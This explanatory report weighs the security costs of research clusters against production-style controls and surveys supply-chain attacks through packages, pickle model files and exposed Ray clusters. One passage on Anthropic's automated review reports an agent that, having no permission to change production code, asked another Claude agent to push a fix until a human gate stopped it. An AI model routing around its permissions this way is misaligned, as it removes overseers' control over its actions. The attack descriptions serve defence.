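# Security in AI research clusters and production systems: what fast experimentation costs and what protection costs

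## How does a research cluster differ from a production system?

An AI laboratory's production environment is the set of systems that serve customers, such as a chatbot and its billing, and staff change it only through a controlled release process. A research cluster is a large group of networked machines on which staff run experiments and train new models. The machines contain accelerators, chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) that do the arithmetic of AI training. A program or job submitted to the cluster is called a workload. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), which describes two clusters at Meta, includes change in its definition of a research cluster and says operators should expect "constantly changing workloads with potentially unforeseen needs".

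Teams usually secure a production environment by having a second person read every change, pinning the version of every component and keeping permissions narrow. These rules slow experiments down, sometimes badly. But exempting experiments from them is risky, because a research cluster runs a lot of code that only its author has read, close to some of the laboratory's most valuable assets.

### One experiment

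Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model gets better at arithmetic when its training examples run from easy to hard. The experiment is hypothetical, but the computing setup described here comes from Meta's two clusters, with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, and from SAKURAONE, an 800-GPU cluster in Japan. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) records what ran on that cluster while a single project used it to build a medical language model.

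The work starts in a notebook, a document that mixes notes with code and runs the code a piece at a time. The researcher reaches it over an encrypted connection to one of the cluster's front-end machines. She writes sixty lines of Python to sort the examples, and nobody else has read them. She also installs a package for grading arithmetic from a public index. Quite possibly nobody at the laboratory has read the package, and the installer also fetches whatever other software it needs. All of this outside software counts as dependencies. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, mentions one data-mining application with 150 of them. The request for the package is also the experiment's first egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the environment.

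To run her code on other machines, a researcher also has to send the software it depends on. She packs the script, the packages and the training framework (such as PyTorch, a library that turns a description of a model into GPU operations) into a container image. A container is a packaged program with its files, isolated from the other programs on the machine. This isolation is limited because all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It isolates more strongly, since an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the simulation. Meta's engineers ran jobs directly on the hardware, without virtual machines, partly to spare researchers the complexity. On SAKURAONE, researchers can run container images without administrator rights.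 This is a small example of least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task requires.

Next she submits the job, requesting this image and one machine with eight GPUs. A scheduler puts the job in a queue and assigns it a free machine. All three clusters use a scheduler named Slurm. At Meta, the job's place in the queue depends on things like the project's allocation and how long the job has waited, but not on whether the code is safe. Researchers submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to the larger Meta cluster and 4,400 to the smaller one. More than 40% of training jobs used a single GPU, for development or for evaluating a model.

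Once the job starts, it reads its training data from storage that all the machines share. It periodically saves a checkpoint there, which is a copy of the model weights (the numbers learned so far) plus whatever else the program needs to resume after a machine fails. On Meta's clusters, a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours on average before a failure, and the larger jobs typically saved a checkpoint every hour. SAKURAONE's designers also planned for hourly checkpoints, of several terabytes each, for a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 machines. These checkpoints create a security risk because a long run leaves a series of nearly finished models on shared storage, and anyone who copies one can run it.

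After forty minutes the error curve is flat, so the researcher cancels the job, changes three lines and submits it again. Short runs and cancellations like this are ordinary. On the SAKURAONE cluster, most jobs finished within tens of minutes, and jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues attribute this to users scheduling long training runs for more time than necessary, then stopping them once the model had converged or the run was no longer useful. If the arithmetic idea still looks promising after a few rounds, the same script may run on 32 machines for a week, even though only one person has read it.

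### One change to a service

Now suppose an engineer at the same laboratory writes a four-line change to let the chatbot accept longer files. Amazon and Google have both published descriptions of how they release changes like this to customers, and the path below combines them.

A colleague first reviews each code change. At Amazon, the reviewer checks whether the code is correct and has enough tests, whether monitoring will detect problems, and whether the team can undo the change, according to an article by its engineer Clare Liguori reprinted in Amazon Web Services' comments to NIST (2021). The release pipeline blocks any change that hasn't been approved. An automated system then builds the program, at Amazon without any network access, and signs the result. In Google's release gate, described in *Binary Authorization for Borg* (last updated May 2024), the build step also produces provenance,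 a signed record of the source code, dependencies and settings that went into the program. Any later alteration of the program invalidates the signature.

The new version then goes to staging, where copies of the service run without customers. A typical Amazon team has several such copies, the last of them as close to production as the team can make it, and automated tests use the service there as a customer would. Release begins on a single machine or container, which typically handles at most a tenth of a region's requests. After at least an hour, the pipeline releases the new version to the rest of one quiet region. After at least twelve more hours, it moves on to a busy region, then to larger and larger groups of regions. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the old version. The four lines reach every region in about four or five business days.

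Google also checks a program when it starts. Its cluster manager, Borg, verifies that the program meets the service's policy, which by default requires submitted code from a verifiable build. The program must pass this check before Borg issues the cryptographic credentials it uses to prove its identity to other services. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, compare this to showing identification and a boarding pass at an airport. The check applies even to staff who otherwise have the authority to deploy. An engineer can override it in an emergency but must record a reason, and Google's central security team receives a notification.

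### Where the two paths part

| | Research cluster | Production environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who may run code | Anyone with a share of the machines, and now AI models too | The release pipeline, after a second person approves |
| How often code changes | Between one run and the next | Often several times a day, each time through the same gate |
| How long it lives | Tens of minutes for most jobs, over a week for some of the largest | Until the next release, with the old version ready to return |
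| Which versions are fixed | The operators set the system software; the researcher picks the rest | All of them, on record for each build |
| Network access | Outside packages, data and models; very fast links to other machines in the cluster | None during Amazon's builds; afterwards, the services it has permission to use |
| What counts as failure | A wasted week of GPU time, or a misleading result | Anything a customer notices |

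Speed is a less reliable difference than the others, although it is the one most people would expect. Amazon's pipelines send changes to production many times a day and upgrade dependencies at least weekly. Google launches more than four billion containers a week on Borg, according to Lees and Chuvakin, so an automatic gate does not prevent high volume. How long code has to wait compared with how long it will be used matters more. A cautious four-day rollout is short for code that will serve customers for months, but it is 144 times as long as a forty-minute experiment whose result the researcher needs to decide what to try next.

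Researchers and the people who run the cluster also mean different things by failure. On the larger Meta cluster, 24% of jobs ended because the program itself reported an error. On SAKURAONE, 16.9% of jobs failed, but they used only 0.3% of GPU time, mostly because they crashed early. For a researcher, a crash in the first minute is a quick way to find a typing mistake. The people who run the cluster worry about idle hardware, because the parts of a large job all have to run together and one bad component can leave thousands of GPUs waiting. The health checks that Kokolis and colleagues describe run on every machine every five minutes, but they look for broken chips and missing disks and would not detect a thief.

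Models in training now learn to program by writing and running code on research clusters, so some of the unread code there has no human author. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs in which they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

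Google's checks before deployment are about as strict as any that a company has described publicly, but it makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code. It lists this among a few kinds of work that fit badly with human review before deployment, and says it uses other controls in those cases, without describing them. It also lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data. That rule is sensible for most software, because a programmer can usually test a billing system, for example, on made-up customers. It helps much less with AI research, where the sensitive material is often what researchers are studying.

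### What each side holds

Production holds customers' data, their conversations with the chatbot and the weights of released models. It also carries the company's promise that the service will work. A research cluster may hold:

- Unreleased model weights, including every checkpoint that nobody has deleted. A thief who copies a finished model can use it at once and pays nothing for the research behind it.
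- Training code and unpublished methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.
- Data. Guo and colleagues count personal information and patient records among the things that high-performance clusters in general may store.
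- Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens with which people and jobs open storage, code repositories and other services. Some of these work well beyond the cluster.
- The accelerators themselves, since an intruder can put stolen GPU time to use without taking any files.

Weights and methods are valuable in different ways. Stolen weights give the thief one model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also harder to lock up. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' heads, all at the same time, and some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation. (Their study grades protection in five levels, matched to attackers of increasing ability.)

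The label "not production" is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a break-in would do. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) calls unreleased model weights the most important asset to protect in research infrastructure. A thief who could choose between the two systems might well pick the research cluster, because it holds models that haven't been released yet.

### The layers under a job

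The forty-minute job ran on seven layers, from the researcher's own code down to the chips. The examples come from the SAKURAONE cluster where its operators have published them.

| Layer, top to bottom | In the arithmetic experiment | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | Sixty lines that sort the examples | The researcher, many times a day |
| Packages | The grading tool and all its dependencies | Outside developers, whenever they publish |
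| Framework | PyTorch, with Nvidia's libraries for mathematics and communication | Open-source projects and the chip maker; the researcher chooses a version |
| Container runtime | Apptainer, which starts the container and sets its limits | The cluster's operators |
| Kernel and drivers | Rocky Linux, plus the code that lets the kernel operate GPUs and network cards | The operators, with code from outside suppliers |
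| Firmware | Low-level software stored on the GPUs, network cards and circuit boards | The hardware makers |
| Chip | Nvidia H100 | Nobody, once it leaves the factory |

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could enter or influence it, and each row adds some. A malicious package starts with whatever access the researcher's job has. A kernel flaw is worse, because containers depend on the kernel to isolate them from each other. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so tools inside the operating system may not see what the firmware is doing. As a rough guide, if an attacker controls one layer, everything above it is suspect.

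Production systems have the same or nearly the same layers, but they differ in who can change the top three. In production, each change to those layers goes through a release process, though even Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review for every change outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. In a research cluster, anyone with an allocation can replace all three layers within a morning.

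The lower layers look more settled because the operators manage them centrally, but they can be fragile on new hardware. Konishi and colleagues had to coordinate the versions of firmware, kernel and networking software precisely before their cluster was stable. At Meta, a driver bug was the main cause of job failures on the larger cluster in late 2023. An operator who has found a combination that works has a good reason to leave it alone, which may include delaying a security update.

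### What a control costs

Any security control on a cluster has a benefit, slows research, and carries a risk that people will work around it. The benefit is the reduction in the likelihood of theft or sabotage, multiplied by how bad it would be. The losses to research include the hours researchers wait, the GPUs that sit idle meanwhile, and the experiments nobody bothers to run.

If the laboratory blocks outbound connections from the machines that run experiments, a malicious package can no longer send a checkpoint directly to an outside server, which is a considerable benefit. But the researcher's install also fails, and she has to ask someone to approve the grading tool and bring it in. She will probably wait if this takes ten minutes, but if it takes a week, she may download the tool on her laptop and copy it into her home directory, bypassing package screening.

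Workarounds of this kind reduce the benefit. Suppose a screening rule would catch nine in ten bad packages if everybody followed it, but researchers bypass it for a third of their installs. The rule then catches six in ten, on the optimistic assumption that bad packages are no more common among the installs that bypass it. The laboratory still bears most of the burden of screening. It may also know less than before about what is installed, because its records list only the packages that were screened.

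How tempted users are to work around a security measure depends largely on how much it slows their work. Guo and colleagues warned in 2024 that users of high-performance clusters may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow the system or their research. NIST's later rulebook, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), adapts 60 standard controls to such clusters, including those used for AI training, because high performance is a basic requirement there. It is still an open question how well habits from scientific supercomputing suit an AI laboratory. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop on AI data centres included a talk comparing the two, titled "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?"

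Stricter security can be very expensive and greatly slow research, even at a company with strong reasons to accept it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of workloads involving Astra, then its upcoming model, were still on hold until engineers could move them to the stricter environment, with priority given to safety and alignment research.

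## Why does production-style review slow research, and by how much?

Review slows research mainly because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next. If someone has to approve every run, the waits add up. Public measurements of the total delay are scarce, and the best-known ones come from ordinary software teams. Simple arithmetic helps show how large the loss could be and what it depends on.

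### Where the time goes

The researcher with the arithmetic experiment will throw away much of what she writes. Suppose she abandons nine of every ten scripts, and a colleague needs half an hour to review each one. The colleague then spends five hours reviewing for every script that survives, four and a half of them on code that nobody will run again. Half an hour is better spent reviewing a change to the chatbot, because that change may serve customers for months.

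This is a good argument against reviewing experiments for quality, but a weaker one against reviewing them for security. A script that runs only once, for forty minutes, still has time to copy a checkpoint. A laboratory could reasonably ignore whether throwaway code is tidy but still want to know which files it opens and which outside machines it contacts.

Waiting for approval also slows research more than production work. A production engineer can usually start on another change while waiting, since it rarely depends on how the last one turned out. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to choose the next. If sorting the examples from easy to hard makes no difference, she might try a different measure of difficulty or drop the idea, and she needs the error curve to decide.

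Review probably slows interactive debugging most. When a job on 32 machines hangs, an engineer types a command, reads the output and decides what to type next. Twenty commands might take half an hour. If a second person had to approve each command and took ten minutes each time, the session would last almost four hours, with 256 GPUs idle throughout. A second person watching the same screen could approve commands much faster, but would also have to spend half an hour on the session.

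Production teams prefer releases that many other people have already used, but a researcher trying out a new kind of layer, or a chip that arrived last month, may need a function that exists only in the nightly development build of PyTorch. If the rules allow only official releases, she can wait for the next one or write the function herself, which adds more code that nobody else has read. If the rules allow the development build after a review, somebody has to look at everything that has changed since the last release, which is far more work than reading her sixty lines.

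### Illustration: a four-hour approval

Suppose an experiment takes two hours from idea to result, including writing the code. A researcher can complete four in an eight-hour day, each building on the last. If every run also needs an approval that takes four hours, each experiment takes six hours, and the researcher averages only 1.3 a day. A question that takes twelve experiments to settle then takes nine days instead of three.

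Working in parallel reduces the slowdown. If the researcher keeps three unrelated experiments going, she is back to four runs a day, although each line of work still advances at a third of its old speed. She can also plan ahead. Suppose each result will be either good or bad, and she knows what she would try next in each case. To cover three rounds, she writes seven scripts (one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third) and submits them together. If the reviewer still takes only four hours, she can finish all three rounds in ten hours, compared with eighteen if she asks for approval each time and six with no approval at all. But the reviewer has to read seven scripts, four of which will never run. Planning ahead also fails when she gets a result she didn't foresee, and unforeseen results are often the important ones.

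A four-hour wait for approval delays a week-long training run by only about 2%, and a careful review might catch a mistake that would have wasted the week. It makes little sense to apply the same approval rule to short and long runs.

AI assistance makes a fixed delay more noticeable. Suppose one of the two hours goes on writing code, and a model cuts that hour to six minutes. Without approvals, the cycle shrinks from 2 hours to 1.1, so the researcher can run almost twice as many experiments. With approvals, it shrinks only from 6 hours to 5.1. This is Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps little if most of the time goes on another part.

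### Illustration: a reviewer's queue

When a review takes four hours, the change may spend most of that time waiting in a queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, called M/M/1, changes arrive at random times and a single reviewer handles them in order, taking a random amount of time over each. If an average of λ changes arrive each day and the reviewer can handle an average of μ, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days. This holds only while λ is smaller than μ; otherwise the queue keeps growing.

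Suppose the reviewer can clear 10 changes a day, which works out at 48 minutes each.

| Changes arriving per day | Share of the day the reviewer is busy | Average time from submission to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | Half a day |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

At eight changes a day, the average delay is half a working day. These are the four hours from the previous example, and the reviewer spends only 48 minutes of them reading the change. At 9.5 changes a day, the average delay is two working days, so increasing the number of changes by less than a fifth quadruples the delay. This happens because a reviewer can't use a quiet morning to get ahead on code that nobody has submitted yet, and because a backlog takes longer to clear the closer she is to being fully busy.

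Six researchers who each manage 1.3 cycles a day produce those eight changes. If each of them works on several changes in parallel to get back to four runs a day, together they will submit 24 changes a day to a reviewer who can clear 10. Parallel work therefore helps one researcher but stops helping when everybody does it, unless the laboratory adds reviewers.

Adding a second reviewer to a queue that receives 9.5 changes a day cuts the average time a change takes to get through review from two days to about an hour. However, each reviewer then has nothing to review for more than half the day, and anyone able to judge this kind of code is probably an expensive engineer with other work to do.

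Real queues rarely get as long as the model predicts, because people adapt. Researchers facing a two-day wait submit fewer changes or combine several into one request. The wait then looks tolerable, but researchers run fewer experiments.

### What studies of approval have measured

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research project on software delivery that began in 2015 and was acquired by Google in 2018. It surveys software workers about how their teams release changes and how well the releases go. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises its 2019 findings on approvals. Requiring approval from a senior manager or a board outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

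The book *Accelerate*, from the same project, gives more detail in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Teams with external approval took longer to get changes to customers, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures, but their proportion of failed changes was no different. The book concludes that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

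DORA attributes the result partly to the size of releases. When approval is slow, teams batch their changes into bigger releases, which are more likely to go wrong. Something similar could happen on a research cluster, since a reviewer will probably read each line less carefully when 600 lines arrive at once than when they arrive 60 at a time.

These findings are correlations, though, and the cause may partly run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to stability problems by adding approvals, so the teams with the most trouble could end up with the most approvals. The surveys also measure reliability, not security. They count a change as failed if it disrupts the service or needs a quick repair, so a change that secretly copied the model weights without disrupting anything would count as a success. The poor results were associated with approval from outside the team.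 DORA (2019) recommended replacing it with peer review, which is roughly what Amazon's teams do before a release. The evidence is therefore a reason to avoid approval by an outside committee, but not to avoid code review by a close colleague.

A laboratory could measure its own slowdown by recording, as DORA suggests, what share of changes needs manual approval and how long they wait for it. It could also count the experiments each researcher completes in a week. OpenAI had a good opportunity to do this in 2026, because it moved workloads to its stricter environment at different times. Comparing each project's pace before and after its move would give at least a rough figure. OpenAI's phrase "great cost and delays" is better evidence than a forecast because it describes what the company experienced, but it doesn't show how much research slowed.

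### What experts expect from stricter security

Estimates of how much the strongest protection would slow research are mostly opinions. RAND's scale of security levels runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who apply the scale to research methods, expect SL1 and SL2 to add very little burden to daily work. Researchers would start to notice the constraints at SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Its measures include auditing outside dependencies, pinning their versions and banning removable storage. SL4 and SL5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. SL4 rules out AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, and SL5 rules out remote work on the protected methods and may involve on-site living quarters.

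The study gives no percentage for the slowdown, and its participants may not have been the best people to estimate one. It drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research. Most were security specialists, who can judge what it takes to stop a spy better than how a day without internet access affects an experiment. Participants generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be costly, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it for a particular organisation.

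*Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), an essay by a staff member at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the losses in more detail. It argues that many people in AI strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. Researchers would wait for approval to run some experiments, to use some tools, and to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. They would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. They might be unable to use the newest models as assistants, a loss that grows as the models improve. The essay expects safety research to suffer more than other research, because much of it involves testing the most powerful model available in many different ways. OpenAI's decision to move safety workloads first would offset some of this. The author still considers strict security worth these losses.

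Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that the extreme separation of information typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5, and so has little reason to exaggerate the loss of productivity. The task force's draft rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), require all code in one zone to be tested and signed, but they place experiments run by AI models outside that zone.

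Setting up the security also takes staff time, before anyone waits for an approval. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, recounts a conversation about a 30-person start-up that might have to halt its work and assign everyone to putting the required security in place. This is one anecdote about a hypothetical situation, but it illustrates why the burden could fall hardest on small companies, since a laboratory with thousands of staff can form a security team without stopping its research.

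Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is more optimistic about preparation. Nevo accepts that there are trade-offs between speed and security, but argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not by itself slow AI progress, because laboratories can leave them switched off until they need them. This is plausible if government agencies do much of the development, as Nevo proposes. It is less plausible for the start-up in Painter's story, where the researchers would have to build the tools themselves. (Nevo is also one of the authors of the RAND study, so the two works are not independent opinions.)

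Companies also seem to expect a real slowdown from added security. Nevo warns that a company investing heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't follow. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic made a related argument when it revised its policy for managing catastrophic risks in February 2026, saying that it would fall behind if it alone slowed down to add protections. This argument covers much more than security review, and a company that wants looser commitments has an interest in stressing the drawbacks of strict ones.

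### Automated review at Anthropic

If human reviewers are the bottleneck, one remedy is to let software do most of the reviewing. In August 2026, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, described how the company does this in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Its model Claude was writing about 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and its engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The same increase in the queue above would turn five changes a day into forty, and the reviewer can clear only ten.

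Engineers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which others can comment on before the changes are merged. At Anthropic, several Claude agents review each pull request. Each agent looks for a narrow class of problems, has access to information about past incidents, and must write a proof that any problem it reports is real. Conventional scanning tools also run. Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Elsewhere, the system logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New reviewing agents start on probation, during which people must approve their comments and staff try to get malicious changes past them.

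The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Much more code now gets real feedback, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults remain, and it could also rise because the code has more faults. Another, more informative figure from Clinton is that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That is a useful gain, but those bugs were presumably accidents, and an attacker who hides something in the code will try to avoid whatever the reviewers look for.

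Neither figure measures time saved. Clinton says the aim was to avoid slowing developers significantly, but gives no waiting times from before and after. The closest thing to evidence on speed comes from Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. Intercom may have changed other things over the same period, but the result suggests that removing some human approvals does not necessarily make software less reliable.

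One incident at Anthropic is a reason to keep people involved at certain points. An agent there could diagnose faults in production but had no permission to change the code. After a model upgrade, it used the company's chat system to ask another Claude agent to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. The agent hadn't broken any technical restriction, because nobody had limited which agents it could ask for help.

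### From product code to experiments

Some of this should work on a research cluster. If an automated reviewer takes five minutes instead of four hours, the researcher in the first illustration gets back to 3.8 cycles a day. The reviewer can look for a connection to an unfamiliar server, or a password left in the code, without knowing what the experiment is for. Laboratories can also sort research by risk. Anthropic lets teams approve their own projects when Claude rates the risk as low enough, and a laboratory could let researchers do the same for a small experiment on public data with no access to unreleased weights.

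Checks of correctness carry over less well to research. Anthropic tests, for example, that user A can never read user B's data. The test has a clear answer, and the rule stays the same from one version to the next. An experiment often has no such rule, because the researcher is running the code to find out what happens. Product reviewers can also draw on past incidents in related systems, but those incidents may be of little help in reviewing a script that somebody wrote this morning to try a new idea.

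Security checks are also difficult because ordinary research can look a lot like theft. Researchers load entire models, copy out the numbers inside them and write very large files, so a reviewer looking for attacks will sometimes stop legitimate work. Meta's larger cluster runs 7,200 jobs a day. If an automated reviewer wrongly stopped 1% of them, people would have to sort out 72 jobs a day, more than seven full-time reviewers could handle at ten each. At 0.1%, one reviewer could cope. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be very low before automation reduces waiting by much, but an automated reviewer tuned to raise few alarms will also miss more attacks.

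Checking a sample afterwards is also less reassuring for experiments than for product changes. A company can usually fix an ordinary bug in a product by restoring the old version, but it can't take back a model that somebody has copied. Sampling may still deter staff from breaking the rules and may reveal a pattern, but it won't prevent the first theft.

Review can also cost more relative to how long the code is used in research, because an experiment may run for only forty minutes while a product change may stay in use for months. Clinton expects spending on automated review to grow with the amount of code, although the price per review should fall. Reviewing every program that a model writes and runs during its own training would be harder still, because each program would need review before it runs and the next training step has to wait for the results. A laboratory has more to gain there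 from limiting what the programs can reach.

### Can better tools remove the trade-off?

Some production habits save researchers time, so the conflict can be overstated. If a library changes overnight and the error curve moves, a researcher may spend days looking for the cause in her own code. Locking each library to a specific version would let her rule out a library change at once and rerun the experiment a year later with the same software. A repeatable build, which produces an identical program from the same source code each time, removes another possible explanation when two runs give different results.

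Containers are another tool that serves both purposes. Nova DasSarma, then the lead systems architect at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that packaging research software in containers was important for both scaling and securing it, although most containers needed extra work to provide the security benefits. More generally, DORA advises organisations to build security controls into the platform and tools that developers use, instead of having people check each change by hand.

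This works well for controls that don't make anybody wait. For example, Clinton calls Anthropic's move to remote coding machines "relatively painless". It also fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' view that the lowest two security levels cost little, so a laboratory that hasn't reached those levels probably can't cite the needs of research as the reason.

The argument fails when it treats fixing a version as the same as controlling who may change it. A researcher can list exact version numbers in a file and edit the file whenever she likes. She gets nearly all of the benefit for her own work, but the laboratory gets much less security. Fixing the version protects her from a malicious update released later, but if the version she chose is already malicious, she will install it every time. To prevent that, somebody or something has to check the package before she can use it. This check takes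 time, and fixing versions doesn't shorten her wait if she needs last night's version of PyTorch.

Repeatable builds have a similar limit, because they let a laboratory confirm that a program matches its source code but not that the source code is harmless. They also don't guarantee that an experiment will give the same result twice, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training.

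Tools help least with controls that work by keeping people and information apart, because faster software can't give researchers information they aren't allowed to have. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require two people to be present for access to highly sensitive methods. At level 5, they would bar anyone from working in more than one of the most secret areas. They regard this as particularly hard for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that the more an organisation tries to defend against, the less it is able to "iterate fast" and collaborate. Better tools can probably remove most of the slowdown from defending against ordinary criminals, but a laboratory that wants to stop the most capable states should expect to lose some research speed however good its tools are.

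## How do packages, model files and research tools let attackers in?

When the researcher in the arithmetic experiment installs her grading tool, she gives strangers' code the same permissions she has. Loading a model or starting a container image from someone else can do the same. Running outside code is a normal part of research, so an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the cluster. Most of the recent attacks of this kind have targeted credentials, and one reached employees' computers at OpenAI in May 2026.

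### What happens during an install

Most Python packages come from PyPI, the Python Package Index, where anyone can publish. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day. When a researcher types one package name, an installer such as pip downloads that package and reads its list of dependencies. It then does the same for each dependency until it has a full set of versions that work together. The lists usually give a range of acceptable versions, and the installer normally takes the newest one in the range. The researcher may therefore install a package she has never heard of, in a version published ten minutes ago.

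In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that even people who had never installed the library themselves might be affected, because AI agent frameworks and similar tools could have installed it as a dependency.

The code in a package can run at several points. Some packages run a script during installation, for example to compile parts written in a faster language. Others do nothing until the researcher's program imports them. A Python package can also add a startup file, which Python reads every time it starts, even if the program doesn't use the package. In November 2026, attackers used startup files against agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. They published two malicious versions 33 minutes apart, according to The Hacker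 News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). Once either version was installed, the malware looked for credentials whenever Python started. Running pip starts Python, so even trying to remove the package could trigger the malware.

Whenever the package's code runs, it can read the keys in the researcher's home directory, and perhaps the checkpoints on shared storage, and it can use the network as freely as her job can. The operating system can't distinguish the package's code from her own sixty lines. A container without administrator rights limits the code's access to the rest of the machine, but it doesn't protect the files she has made available inside it for her experiment.

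The code can also request access that isn't stored on the machine. The Microsoft malware requested new access tokens from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The security company SafeDep, quoted by The Hacker News, pointed out that replacing the stored passwords afterwards doesn't affect those tokens.

Sometimes the installer fetches the wrong package. In December 2022, the nightly build of PyTorch depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own index. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI. PyTorch reported that, because PyPI took precedence, anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between December 25 and December 30 got the PyPI package instead.

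The malicious code ran only if a program explicitly imported the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. It then uploaded environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the SSH keys that people use to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, so it couldn't have taken a model checkpoint, but the attacker might have used a stolen key to get one later. The attack affected only users of the nightly builds, not the stable releases, and researchers have more reason than most programmers to use nightly builds.

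### Model files, model code and container images

Model weights are only numbers, but some file formats used to store them can also run code when loaded, so loading a downloaded model isn't always safer than installing a package. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can call almost any Python function, and loading the file runs them. A malicious pickle file can therefore produce a working model and also copy the researcher's keys. PyTorch's usual checkpoint format is based on pickle, and NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers, also uses it for some kinds of data.

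Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has had a safer default, accepting only weights and a few simple kinds of data. But users can override it with a single setting, and a researcher whose old checkpoint won't load has an obvious reason to do so. Safer formats that can't contain instructions also exist, though many published models don't use them. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loading rules rejected 15% of those. If a laboratory enforced such rules, its researchers would sometimes have to give up a model, convert it somewhere else, or ask for an exception.

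Some models need their own code as well as weights, because their design isn't in the standard libraries. The author can put Python files next to the weights, and Hugging Face's loader will run them if the user turns on an option named "trust_remote_code". Turning it on may be the quickest way to try the model, so someone who wants to compare it with her own will probably do so. A safe format for the weights doesn't protect her from malicious code in those files. Reading the code first helps only if she also pins the version she read, since the author, or whoever takes over the author's account, can change the code the next day.

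A public container image brings in more outside software at once than either of these. It may contain hundreds of programs and libraries, and the researcher sees little beyond a name and a version label. Whether an image is safer than a package depends on how its makers built it. In March 2026, LiteLLM's official image was unaffected by the attack because its makers had pinned every dependency to a specific version. In October, attackers got into the release pipeline, and LiteLLM published a malicious version to both PyPI and its container registry.

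### Tools that accept jobs from anyone

Attackers can sometimes get in through a tool's default settings, without planting anything. Ray, an open-source tool that spreads Python programs over many machines, has an interface for submitting jobs. By default, it ran jobs for anyone who could reach it over the network. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considered this intended behaviour because it expected people to use Ray only inside a trusted network, but some users left the interface open to the internet.

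In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and could also reach credentials and other data on them. Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others.

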